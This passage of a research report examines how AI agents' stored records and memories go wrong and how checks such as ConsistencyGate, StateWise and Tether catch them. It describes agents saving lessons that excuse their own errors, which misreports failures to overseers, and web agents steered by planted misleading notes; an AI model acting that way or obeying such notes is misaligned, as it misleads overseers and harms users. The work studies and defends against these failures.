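3. It runs the command inside a database transaction, which it can undo completely until it commits the result.
4. It collects all the changes, including any that the agent didn't request. Many databases have triggers, which are rules that make further changes automatically, and in this example a trigger also adds a notification.
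5. It compares the approved changes, A, with the observed changes, E. It commits the transaction only if its record of E is complete and E = A. Here, A contains one change and E contains two, so EffectMatch undoes both, even though the database reported success.
6. It saves the decision, and later steps in the work must read it before they proceed.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 business tasks whose correct changes they had worked out beforehand. They introduced faults by leaving out a change, repeating one, altering a value or changing an extra field. A conventional safeguard, which undoes the work whenever a tool reports an error, allowed all 117 of the resulting incorrect states to be saved. EffectMatch allowed none of them to be saved, but it did save all 36 runs without faults. It also accepted 27 runs in which repeating a change had made no difference to the result.

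The check added about a millisecond to a typical task in local tests. Confirming the routes in step 2 added about 15 milliseconds in a separate test on a PostgreSQL database. Some outside services can't hold a change for inspection. With those services, EffectMatch detects a mismatch only after the change has happened, and it can stop later steps but not reverse the change.

The perfect scores are not very surprising, because exact comparison is easy once somebody has supplied the right answer. In 108 further runs with live agents, every result the agents proposed was correct, so those runs tested whether EffectMatch interferes with correct work but not whether it catches mistakes agents make on their own.

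Zhang and colleagues require the approval to come from someone other than the agent, because otherwise EffectMatch would only compare the agent's work with the agent's own intentions. This limits where a company can use the program. An application can often work out the result of a refund or status change in advance, but the research agent's job was to find Halden's account number, so nobody could have listed the correct value beforehand. If the purchasing department had approved the number 4471, EffectMatch would have confirmed only that the field contained 4471. Checking facts that an agent has gathered requires examining the evidence for them.

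### Asking a model whether the evidence supports a record

ConsistencyGate (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses a language model to check records before they are written. The program gives the model a proposed record and its source, and the model scores how well the source supports the record, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The program repeats this, normally five times, and admits the record if the average score is at least 0.7.

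The claim that Halden's payment terms are net 30 came from a salesman's remark about what customers usually get. A model might score it 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, for an average of 0.58, so the record stays out of the database. The claim that Halden's account ends in 4471 would probably score close to 1 every time, because the old invoice shows that number.

Zhang and Li use three measures:

- The contamination rate is the fraction of stored records that are false, judged against their source.
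- Admission precision is the fraction of admitted records that are correct, or one minus the contamination rate.
- Admission recall is the fraction of correct proposed records that the gate admits.

A gate needs both precision and recall, because one that admitted a single true record and rejected everything else would have perfect precision but be useless.

To test the gate, Zhang and Li paired true facts with copies in which a model had changed a detail, such as the country somebody had moved from, so half of the proposed records were false. The results below are for the model Qwen2.5-32B. MSC and LoCoMo consist of long conversations, and the synthetic test uses short, unambiguous texts.

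| Test | Contamination without the gate | Contamination with the gate | Admission recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50% | 1.2% | 100% |
| LoCoMo | 50% | 34.1% | 58% |
| MSC | 50% | 36.7% | 93% |

Zhang and Li treat the synthetic result as an upper bound, and the conversations are a better guide to real use. On LoCoMo, the gate admitted 29 of 50 true facts and 15 of 50 false ones. On MSC, it admitted 38 of 41 true facts, but also 22 of 41 false ones. Other models did better, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which admitted 34 true facts and 8 false ones on LoCoMo.

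In practice, far fewer than half of proposed records are probably false. Suppose one in five is false, close to the rate of unjustified notes that Liu and Zhao found. At Qwen's LoCoMo rates, if 1,000 records were proposed, the gate would admit 464 of the 800 true records and 60 of the 200 false ones. The false share would fall from 20% to about 11%, but the gate would reject 336 true records to keep out 140 false ones.

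The LoCoMo and MSC tests were also easier than real use because Zhang and Li had already placed the true facts in the memory that the gate searched for evidence. If the false version had arrived first, the same check could have favoured it. A check that follows the majority of stored records can also protect false records when they are the majority.

Asking the model ten times instead of once improved precision by at most about two percentage points on the synthetic test. Repetition averages out random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Zhang and Li acknowledge that consistency is only a stand-in for correctness.

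### Why a note's citations can mislead a verifier

ConsistencyGate rejected so many true facts on LoCoMo partly because the evidence for them was scattered across long conversations. Liu and Zhao studied a related problem. Memory software may cite the messages a note is based on, but these citations may cover only part of the evidence, so reading the cited messages may not be enough to check the note.

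Suppose Halden's salesman writes on Monday that the food company's boxes will now come from the Leiden plant, and on Thursday that "orders from there" must be paid within fourteen days. An agent records that Halden's orders from Leiden must be paid within fourteen days, but cites only Thursday's message. A verifier that reads only that message can't tell that "there" means Leiden, so it rejects a correct note.

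Liu and Zhao measured how often notes that seem unsupported by their citations have support elsewhere in the history. They judged 400 notes twice, first using only the cited passages, then with up to 12 more passages found by searching the rest of the history. They excluded anything written after the note, because it couldn't have justified the note at the time. They also didn't count earlier notes as independent evidence, because those could derive from the same messages. Nearly 60% of the notes that seemed unsupported at first had support in the wider history.

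Three models then decided which notes to admit. With the wider history, they admitted more of the valid notes whose citations were incomplete. The share rose from 82% to 94% with one model, from 58% to 96% with another and from 86% to 98% with the third. However, the first model still admitted about 90% of all valid notes, so it must have begun rejecting others that it had previously accepted.

The models were much worse at rejecting unsupported notes. They admitted 59% to 89% of them, depending on the model and method, and for two of the three models, the wider history alone made this worse. Liu and Zhao call the difficulty the distributed-evidence paradox. A valid note often depends on several messages, so the verifier needs to see them all. But when an invalid note combines several true facts, seeing evidence for each makes the combination more convincing. In the Boston example, a verifier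 that finds both the move and the new job can easily miss that nobody linked them.

Checking every part of a note separately didn't reliably reduce the number of unsupported notes admitted. Liu and Zhao also found that asking a verifier to check additional true details could make it reject more valid notes. Each extra detail is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake, much as each extra record added a chance of error in the payment that needed five records.

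These results make ConsistencyGate's figures look somewhat optimistic. Planted errors change concrete details, so a verifier can often find them by comparing the record with its source. Errors that memory software makes on its own can be subtler, such as an invented cause.

### Separating the work, the lesson and the review

ConsistencyGate's tests used the same model to write records and to verify them, so the check could easily repeat the writer's misreading. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) address this risk in *Beyond Self-Reflection* for agents that save lessons from their own work. They describe a self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error and then saves a lesson that endorses or excuses it instead of recording the failure accurately. Suppose a rule forbids paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. An agent tries to use one and the system refuses. The agent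 blames the order of its steps and saves advice to reorder them and try again, so the next agent will also attempt the forbidden payment.

Their method, Execute-Distill-Verify, divides the work between three models:

- **Execute.** Two agents based on different models each perform the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
- **Distill.** A third model compares the four attempts with the task's rules and the feedback from its tools. It then proposes lessons and states when each one applies.
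- **Verify.** The two original agents review each proposed lesson separately, using all the evidence. The lesson enters the memory only if both approve it.

Human annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each lesson, looked for traps in lessons from a set of retail tasks. They found traps in 22% of lessons when one agent reflected on its own work, 11% when a single model compared four of its own attempts, and 5% with Execute-Distill-Verify.

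Zhu and colleagues also measured the review step separately, on a pool of proposed lessons of which 80% were correct. Scaled to 1,000 lessons, the results were:

| Who must approve | Correct lessons kept (of 800) | Wrong lessons kept (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 800 | 200 |
| Reviewer A | 720 | 80 |
| Reviewer B | 704 | 64 |
| Both | 656 | 24 |

Requiring both votes raised precision to 96.5% but discarded 18% of the correct lessons. The table also gives a rough idea of whether the reviewers made the same mistakes. Reviewer A accepted 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B accepted 32%. If their errors had been independent, about 13% of the wrong lessons (0.40 × 0.32) would have passed both reviewers, and the actual figure was 12%. These two reviewers therefore show little sign of sharing errors, although Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in the pool, and other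 pairs of models may share more.

Keeping wrong lessons out of an agent's memory appears to matter. Zhu and colleagues selected new retail tasks for which the agent's memory returned a known trap, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the bad lesson in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. Removing the lesson reduced the error to 30% and raised completion to 55%. Correcting it instead reduced the error to 20% and raised completion to 65%. Because every task was chosen for its trap, the results show how much harm a bad lesson can do when an agent retrieves it, but are little evidence of how often that happens.

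### Errors in the evidence, costs, and later changes

A check can repeat the writer's error even when it uses a different model, because both models may read the same misleading evidence. None of these four checks would have involved phoning Halden. A verifier that compared 4471 with the old invoice would have found a match. Searching the company's earlier mail would have helped only if Halden had announced the new account there. Two reviewers with the same mail could both have approved the old number. Execute-Distill-Verify has this limitation by design, since its reviewers judge the evidence already collected and don't rerun the task to test the lesson.

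Checking methods also vary greatly in the time and computation they need. ConsistencyGate takes about a third of a second per record when it queries the model five times, or nearly an hour a day for a company whose agents write 10,000 records daily. A faster version queries the model once and reads its confidence directly. It takes about a fortieth of a second per record but was less accurate on long conversations. Execute-Distill-Verify used 85% more tokens to build its memory than an agent reflecting on a single attempt. Most of that went on repeating the tasks, and the final review added only about 6% to the tokens used in the earlier steps.

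Agents store a great deal that nobody will ever read, and checking all of it wastes money. The argument that a company writes a record once and reads it many times doesn't apply to these records. A company could reserve the expensive checks for fields where an error could cause serious harm, such as bank accounts and access rights.

Rejecting true records can also cause problems, because a later agent may need the missing information. One compromise is to save a doubtful record but mark it as unverified, though this again relies on later readers to act on the label.

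Checking a record on entry cannot keep it true if the facts later change. If the research agent had filled in Halden's profile a year earlier and phoned to confirm the account, 4471 would rightly have passed every test, but the change of banks would still have made it false.

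## The case for checking records again before acting on them

Neither of the earlier remedies would have caught Halden Packaging's change of banks. Full provenance would have traced 4471 to one of Halden's own invoices, and an admission check would have confirmed that the invoice contained that number, but neither would have shown which account Halden was using on the day of the payment.

Supporters of re-checking treat every stored record as a dated claim. On this view, an agent should read "Halden's account is 4471" as "Halden's invoice of fourteen months ago gave account 4471", which stays true even if the account changes. The agent then knows that it still has to find out whether the account has changed. A re-check can also catch a record that was false from the start, so the agent doesn't have to work out which kind of error it might be facing.

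How soon a record needs a re-check depends on how often such facts change and how much is at stake. Suppose that 4% of suppliers change banks each year, that a payment to an old account is lost for good, and that a phone call costs €10. If somebody confirmed an account t years ago, the chance that it has changed since is

1 − 0.96ᵗ

After fourteen months the chance of a change is nearly 5%, so paying €18,400 without calling has an expected cost of about €860. A €10 call is worth making once that chance exceeds 0.05%, which happens after about five days. For a €200 order the threshold is 5%, reached after fifteen months. Checking the record on entry can't settle whether a later call is worthwhile, because nobody knows then what later agents will use the record for.

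### Models often miss that a record is out of date

Several experiments suggest that agents don't reliably notice outdated records, even when the newer information is in the context window. This is a reason for companies not to leave re-checking to the agents.

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaced a lower-numbered one on the same subject. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when shown the current answer and three unrelated statements. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every mistake repeated the outdated answer. However, many of the "current" answers were invented and the outdated ones often matched the real world, so the models may have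 preferred what they had learned in training rather than what was older.

Records often go out of date without any new statement directly contradicting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for advice on gear for cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never mentions giving up cycling, but an assistant shouldn't plan a bike commute for that week. The benchmark has 400 such cases. For each, the researchers asked models whether the old fact still held, asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made a practical request that depended on it. The best model answered acceptably 55.2% of the time. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have since been overtaken, so current models may do better.

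In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents short notes with plausible but wrong advice that referred to real buttons and menus on the site. A model judged whether each agent's first step followed the advice. The table shows the results on up to 77 tasks. The success rates cover only the tasks where the agent followed the note.

| Model | Followed the advice | Success without the note | Success with the note |
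|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49% | 24% |

The stronger models followed wrong notes about as often as the weaker ones, but their success rates fell further because they would otherwise have completed more tasks. Only the two largest drops are clearly more than chance, and the researchers had picked tasks where notes were known to matter. But they found the same pattern in 231 longer tasks that they hadn't selected this way, where wrong notes lowered four models' success rates by 9.5 to 26 points.

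When a wrong note led the two Qwen models away from the path they would have taken without it, they returned to that path in only 7% to 15% of runs. So an agent can't count on noticing the problem later from the pages it sees.

Chen and colleagues added a general instruction to verify before acting, which reduced the harm that wrong notes did to Qwen3.5-27B by 17.2 points. It also reduced the benefit of good notes by 11 points, because the agent became more reluctant to follow any note. Another approach was to attempt each task without notes and use them only after a failure. With good notes, this worked slightly better than always supplying them, but it suits only tasks where failures are visible and harmless, unlike a payment to the wrong account.

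These notes were written to mislead, and all the tasks took place on websites, so the results don't show how often ordinary records mislead agents. Still, they suggest that agents should re-check records as a fixed step in their work. The survey *Always-On Agents* found that few memory systems have an explicit step for re-checking.

### StateWise: finding the record behind an action

An agent may retrieve dozens of records for one task, and most don't affect what it does. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find and check the few that do.

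The researchers first looked for the problem in 100 real sessions between coding agents and their users. A model identified 60 possible cases in which an agent relied on an earlier fact despite evidence against it and something then went wrong. The researchers checked the cited messages and their order, and kept 40 of the cases. The consequences included failed tasks, corrections by users and unsafe changes to code. The researchers call these cases candidates because a model did the initial labelling, and most of the sessions involved one family of agents.

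One of their examples concerns a branch, which is a separate line of work on a piece of software. A stored record describes the branch as unprotected, but the project's rules have changed and now forbid anyone to overwrite its history. The agent reads the old record and plans a "force push", which would do exactly that. StateWise then takes these steps:

1. **Pause the action.** The agent has proposed something with outside effects, so StateWise holds it back and gathers the records connected with it.
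2. **Change one record at a time.** The agent plans again with a single record removed or altered and everything else the same. If changing the protection record leads to a different plan, that record is "decision-critical". StateWise also keeps a record on the list if this test is inconclusive and the action could have serious consequences.
3. **Verify the records on the list.** StateWise looks at each record's source, age and scope, and at any conflicting evidence. If that doesn't settle the matter, it runs a read-only query on the live project, or asks the developer if the record concerns something only the developer can decide. It then marks the record valid, defective or unresolved.
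4. **Save the correction.** The new value replaces the old one, but only within the scope that the evidence covers. StateWise keeps the old value and the evidence as part of the record's lineage.
5. **Plan again.** The agent makes a new plan from the corrected records. A separate check compares this plan with the records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If a necessary record is still unresolved, StateWise stops the task.

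In the example, the agent now opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review its changes before they enter the branch.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks, changing one important record and leaving everything else alone. The agent had to act in 125 of the tasks, and in the other 25 the right response was to stop.

| Condition | Correct outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
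| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the bad record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent still failed more than half the tasks because it lacked information it needed. StateWise did better with a wrong record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one. Repairing the record can't fully explain this result, so the extra checks and planning probably helped with other mistakes too.

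Simply prompting the agent to refresh its information was less effective than using StateWise. On a separate set of 150 tasks, the prompted agent refreshed its information in 105, but only 42.0% of outcomes were correct and 15.3% involved an unsafe action. StateWise produced correct outcomes in 88.7% of the same tasks, with no unsafe actions. The prompted agent chose what to inspect, and it often failed to correct the record that mattered.

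Saving the correction helped with later work. The researchers ran 32 sequences of four tasks each, clearing the conversation and workspace after each task but keeping the memory. With StateWise, the agent completed 92.7% of the second, third and fourth tasks correctly, about as many as when the records were correct from the start. With MemLineage, the system of signed entries and inherited trust levels, it completed 1.0%. MemLineage is meant to catch records from unreliable sources, but these records were wrong for a different reason.

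Verification was the most important step in StateWise. Without it, the rate of correct outcomes fell by 78.7 points and the agent completed none of the tasks that required an action. Removing either the replanning or the final check lowered the rate by only 2.7 points. StateWise therefore depends heavily on having something reliable to verify against. In these tests, a query could establish each machine-readable fact, a simulated developer answered the other questions, and each task had only one bad record. Verification would be harder for a company whose vendor file contains several related errors or whose suppliers are slow to answer.

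### Tether: when the change happens somewhere else

A record can become false because of a change to something it doesn't mention. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, describe an agent that checks software before publishing it. The library grouse v2 uses the AI model aspen v3, which is digitally signed with the key onyx v4. In its first session, the agent checks all three, finds that they pass, and saves the results. In session 23, the user mentions a security notice revoking onyx v4. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2.

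The agent retrieves a record that the library grouse v2 passed verification. The record was correct when the agent wrote it, but the library no longer passes because it depends on a model signed with a revoked key. An agent with an ordinary memory published the library without checking it again.

The rule for passing is

pass(v) = own(v) and pass(u) for every u that v directly rests on

Here v is an exact version of an object, and own(v) is true if nothing is wrong with that version itself. Once the key is revoked, own(onyx v4) is false, so onyx v4 fails. Aspen v3 depends on onyx v4, so it fails too, although nothing is wrong with the model itself. Grouse v2 depends on aspen v3, so it also fails.

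A better model wouldn't necessarily solve this. An agent retrieves only a limited number of records, about ten in these tests, chosen for their relevance to the request. Imagine two stores that are identical except that one also contains the news about onyx v4. If an agent asked to publish grouse v2 retrieves the same ten records from both, and none of them concerns the key, it has the same information in both cases. It will then make the same decision, or choose with the same probabilities, even though it should refuse if the key has failed and publish otherwise. To be right in both cases, it has to run the check that its memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

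In the experiments, agents with ordinary memory published the failing object in 645 of the 657 decisions of this kind that they made without a check. Retrieving a record about the failure helped, but they still published 199 of 318 objects. They had the record but didn't reliably work out what the failure affected.

When an agent checks a result, it can usually see what the result depends on, but news of a later failure may arrive many sessions afterwards. Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, therefore saves each result with links to the exact versions it depends on. For example, grouse v2 links to aspen v3, which links to onyx v4.

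Before an agent reads any results, a simple program follows these links through the entire store. It changes a result from "passed" to "not established" if anything further along the chain has failed, has an unsettled result, or has a newer version on record. The agent then runs a new check. The agent never sees the links. Following them takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per request and requires no calls to a language model.

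The researchers tested Tether on FALLOUT, a benchmark they built from simulated conversations about software, research data and manufacturing. The main test had 2,903 publishing decisions, including 1,364 about objects that failed only because of something upstream. They compared Tether with the same memory without links, and with three existing memory systems.

| Memory | Upstream-failing objects published | Checks per object |
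|---|---|---|
| No memory; check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 9% | 0.83 |
| Withdraw all earlier results after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether published four of the 1,364 objects and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Without links, the agent published 55% of objects one link from the failure and 71% of objects three or more links away.

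A-Mem connects notes on similar subjects, and Graphiti marks a fact as outdated when a newer one contradicts it. Neither feature fits this problem well, because a revoked key doesn't contradict a statement that a library passed. Agents using these systems were fairly safe mainly because they checked most objects anyway, even before anything had failed.

### Missing links and missed news

Tether can withdraw a result only if the chain of links is complete. In the main test, the user explained what each object depended on in the same message that asked for the check, and Tether recorded 2,574 of the 2,578 links. Wang and colleagues then tried a harder version in which this information came in a different session.

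| When the user explained the dependency | Links recorded | Upstream-failing objects published |
|---|---|---|
| With the request for a check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the chain was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Longer chains are more likely to have a missing link. If each link independently has a 10% chance of being missing, a chain of three is incomplete 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time.

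The choice of memory system also depended on how many checks the agent could make. With A-Mem and Graphiti, bad publications stayed at 2% to 3% in this version because the agent checked nearly everything. When the researchers told it to rely on memory instead, it published 37% of the failing objects with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether. They advise checking everything if the agent's links may be incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

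The original failure also has to be recorded in the store. Wang and colleagues replayed 24 real security advisories about software written in Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a re-check, Tether prevented every bad publication further down the chain, while the memory without links allowed 62% of them. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the software that writes the memory usually failed to record which versions were affected. The agent then published about two-thirds of the directly affected versions, whether it used Tether or the memory without links.

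Tether still published none of the objects further down the chain in those cases, but this was partly luck. Its rule is to re-check when the store lists a newer version of a module, and the store already listed a corrected version of each affected one. Without that rule, the agent published 54% of those objects.

The rule about newer versions also has a drawback. In the main test, it withdrew 9.6% of the results for objects that still passed. A new check restored them only until the next reading, because the newer version stayed on record and triggered another withdrawal.

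Results varied with the model that wrote the memory. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tether let through 30% of the upstream-failing objects, compared with 78% without links. That model missed many dependencies and many of the failures that users mentioned in passing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed far fewer, and with it Tether let through 0.6%.

Links would have helped in Halden's case only after somebody in the company had recorded the change of banks. They would then have led from the old account number to the profile's status and the digest. But the company's store had no record of the change, so Tether had nothing to follow. Tether can identify the records that a known change affects, but somebody still has to check with a source outside the company to discover the change.

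### Undoing what depended on a bad record

The idea behind Tether is much older than language models. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, which store the reasons for each of a program's beliefs. If a reason fails, the system withdraws the beliefs that no longer have support. Doyle's approach works well when a program records its own reasoning step by step, but an AI agent's reasons may be scattered across a conversation, so another model has to find them and may miss some.

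After withdrawing a record, a company still has to decide what to do with everything built on it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes a method that first takes all the affected records out of use and then rebuilds those that the remaining evidence supports. This order prevents agents from acting on the old records during repairs. In memory systems that didn't track these dependencies, between 92.4% and 99.7% of later actions still depended on invalid information. A company may want to keep the withdrawn records as history, as *PACMI* (2026) proposes, since an auditor might need to know which account number was on file last year.

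*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes extending this from records to whole tasks. Software would log each task's footprint, meaning everything it reads and writes. If a task turns out to be wrong, the software would undo its writes and any tasks that read them, and leave unrelated work alone.

In Halden's case, the footprints would look like this:

| Task | Read | Wrote |
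|---|---|---|
| Fill in the profile | Old invoice, salesman's email | Account number, payment terms |
| Check for missing fields | Profile | Status "complete" |
| Write the digest | Profile | Digest entry |
| Pay the invoice | Profile, digest, new invoice | Bank transfer |

If the company undid the first task, it would also have to undo the other three. An agent that had booked a delivery from Halden without reading the profile could keep its booking.

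The company could also use the same logs to check whether saved work is still usable. Mraz and colleagues suggest that a result remains valid if none of the data its task read has changed since. This check would take little effort for facts held in the company's own databases, but it wouldn't detect a change that Halden made at its bank and never reported.

The proposal is at an early stage, and the supporting experiments involve only four coding tasks. In one of them, running several agents in parallel saved about 40% of the time but broke the software, because agents relied on code that others had changed. A revised plan that accounted for these dependencies worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the tasks one by one.

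Some actions can't be undone. The company can ask for its €18,400 back, but it can't reverse the transfer the way it could reverse a change to a database field. The memory system described in *MemTX* (2026) reverses actions where it can and only logs the irreversible ones that were based on a bad record. It also can't repair records if nobody wrote down how they were derived. Both limits are reasons to check the record before paying rather than clean up afterwards.

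### What re-checking costs

Constant re-checking might remove the main benefit of having a memory. Chu (2026) measured this in *When Evidence Changes*, using short hospital records and two small language models. The agents had to list a patient's medication after somebody withdrew a document filed by mistake. Some agents read all the current documents each time, while others used stored facts and summaries, which the software repaired after the change.

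With Qwen2.5-7B, re-reading used an average of 1,827 tokens per run, including the work before and after the change. Repairing only the affected parts of the memory used 7,375, and rebuilding the whole memory used 9,717. The repair itself used few tokens, but the software first had to extract and summarise the facts, which used more tokens than it saved.

With longer documents of about 10,000 tokens, however, a stored memory became cheaper than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses, though partly because the extraction step was cut short. Reading only the documents relevant to the task was cheapest at every length. If a vendor's contract is two pages long, opening it for each payment may therefore cost less than maintaining a summary.

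However, reading a document is among the checks that take the least work. Others involve a phone call, a laboratory test or a long security scan. Wang and colleagues estimate that Tether's extra bookkeeping saves tokens overall if a check uses more than about 5,400 tokens, or 1,600 if agents use the same memory for many more requests. StateWise adds a different kind of work, since it may have to plan an action again for every record it tests.

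Having a person approve every action doesn't replace checking the records. When Peng and colleagues tried this kind of approval, no unsafe action took place, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct. Approval blocked bad actions but didn't correct the records that had led to them, so the agent still couldn't identify the right action. People may also start approving requests without reviewing them if they receive too many.

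### Facts with no outside source

Some records can't be checked against anything current. A manager who explained a decision two years ago may have left the company, and a customer's remark on the phone may survive only in an agent's note. In StateWise, the developer can settle questions about their own intentions, but the task stops if nobody can answer. Stopping is sensible before deleting a database, but it would be impractical for every small decision because agents would leave a lot of work unfinished.

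A company can only judge these records by their origin and date. It might let an agent act on an old note about a customer's preferred delivery time, because a mistake would do little harm, but not on a note that the customer agreed to a higher price.

Finally, a fact can change between the check and the action. Databases can prevent this for the data they hold. The software in Chu's experiments won't save an action if any record the agent read has changed since. Mraz and colleagues want outside services to offer similar protection by letting an agent make a change on condition that the facts behind it still hold. They also want services to treat an agent's changes as provisional until the agent confirms them. Most existing services are designed for human users who make few requests and seldom need to undo one, so an agent that phones Halden in the morning and pays in the afternoon still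 runs a small risk that the facts have changed in between.

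## What customer, vendor and deployment systems record about who wrote an entry

All three views depend on information that a company's databases may not keep. An agent can judge a value by its origin only if the database recorded that origin. A later agent can rely on an admission check only if the record shows that somebody did it. An agent deciding whether to phone Halden Packaging again needs the date of the last call. Most business databases log changes, but mainly to help administrators investigate mistakes, and an agent that reads a value often doesn't receive the log with it.

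### Field history in two customer databases

Salesforce and HubSpot, two of the most widely used CRMs, can both keep a field history, which lists the changes to a field. A full entry gives the old value, the new value, the user who made the change and the time.

Salesforce keeps a field's old value after an agent changes it only if an administrator had already turned on history tracking for that type of record and then for that field. According to Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail*, the standard version covers up to 20 fields per type of record and keeps their history for 18 to 24 months. A paid extension covers up to 200 fields and keeps their history until somebody deletes it.

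The history is also weakest for the kind of text that language models write. The paid extension can't track long text fields, where a company might keep call summaries and account notes. According to Salesforce Ben, a website for Salesforce users, the standard history shows only who made a change and when for some types of field, and some automated changes go unrecorded if the current user lacks the right permission.

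HubSpot instead limits the number of revisions to 45 for each field of a contact and 20 for each field of a company, deal or support ticket, according to its *Export property history*. If an agent revises a deal's expected closing date every working day, 20 revisions cover four weeks.

HubSpot also labels each change with its source, and several of its more than fifty labels identify AI. "HubSpot AI" covers AI features in its own tools, and "Customer Agent" comes with the agent's name. "Custom Agent", still in beta, also shows who created the agent. HubSpot's *View a record's property history* explains that a user can search a record's history for one of these labels and restore the values that the source replaced, which would be useful if an agent turned out to be unreliable. An agent from another company may be harder to identify, because the label "Integration" covers any connected app,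 whether or not it uses a language model.

These labels identify who wrote an entry but not the evidence for it. If an agent changed a customer's phone number, the label doesn't show whether the customer typed the new number into a chat or the agent took it from an old email signature.

Field history doesn't show when somebody last checked a value. It records only changes, so an employee who phones a customer and finds that the address is still correct leaves no entry. HubSpot's *June 2026 Rollup* (2026) describes a change that may merge repeated reports of the same subscription status if they come from an automated source within 24 hours. This makes the history easier to read but removes the evidence that a later report agreed with the first. A company can add its own "last verified" field, but an agent could fill that in without verifying anything.

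### What the reading agent receives

An employee can open a field's history with a few clicks, but a program has to request it. HubSpot's *Contacts API*, the guide for programs that read and edit contacts, includes a sample reply for a contact named Lorelai Gilmore. The reply contains her name, email address, ID number, and the dates the record was created and last modified, but it doesn't name an author. The modification date applies to the whole record, so correcting her surname would make her email address look newly updated too. Halden's profile had the same problem when the second agent changed its status.

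The program can get past values by adding a parameter to its request. In *Add a standard “Last Modified By” property for CRM records*, the developer kosalaindrasiri asked HubSpot for a simpler feature, a standard field showing whether a user, a workflow or an outside program made the last change. Without that field, two synchronised databases can keep sending each other the same update, because neither can recognise its own changes.

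Many agents now connect to these databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving language models access to tools. HubSpot's MCP connection lets agents read and edit contacts, companies, deals and tickets. HubSpot's list of the data agents can read, last updated in November 2026, doesn't include field history.

An agent using the connection described in Salesforce's *SObject All MCP Server* receives only the fields it names in its query. Salesforce stores field history separately from the record, so an ordinary query for a customer doesn't return it. To update a record, the agent supplies the record's type, its ID and the new values. The update tool, much like the one the research agent used for Halden's profile, has no parameter for a source or a degree of confidence.

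Salesforce lets administrators attach guidance to a type of record, for example to tell agents which of two revenue fields gives more accurate forecasts. An administrator could use this to warn that agents often infer payment terms from emails. But the same warning would appear for every customer, so an agent reading it couldn't tell which customers' terms were inferred.

Ramzipoor (2026) argues in *Your CRM single source of truth may be lying to AI* that experienced employees make up for such gaps because they know which records to doubt and when to check another system, whereas an agent "inherits the CRM system's authority without human skepticism". The article comes from ServiceNow, which sells a competing product, but documentation from Salesforce and HubSpot supports the concern.

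### Whose name appears on an agent's change

Even a complete field history can be misleading about who made a change, because many agents make changes under someone else's name. Salesforce's *Employee Agents and Foundations* says that its assistants for staff act as the logged-in user who prompted them. Outside agents that connect through Salesforce's MCP service also act as a user, and as of June, Salesforce (2026) had no plans to let them connect without a person granting access.

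This protects the data, since an agent can't read or change anything that its user couldn't. But the database also automatically puts a person's name on a value that a language model chose, and Ward warned that agents defer to entries that carry a human name.

Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* describes a separate log that puts requests from these outside agents in their own category. An administrator could compare users and times to work out which changes came from an agent. An agent that reads the customer's record doesn't see this log.

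In other companies, several agents share one account. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity. If Halden's four agents shared an account, the log would show three edits and a payment by the same user. An investigator could see their order, but not that the edit marking the profile "complete" came from an agent that only looked for empty fields. The company also couldn't withdraw one agent's records without sorting them from the others'.

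Giving each agent its own account solves much of the problem of telling an agent's actions from a person's. Glean, which makes workplace search software and agents, offers this as an option. By default, its logs list an agent's actions under the person who started the agent. When the agent has its own account, the logs list its actions under that account and list the person separately.

Even when an agent has its own account, the username usually identifies only one of the four things that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish: the trained model, the agent's configuration (its instructions and tools), the particular run, and the authority that a person delegated to the agent. If a company replaces the model behind its "vendor agent" and errors increase, it also needs the date of the replacement to find the records that the new model wrote.

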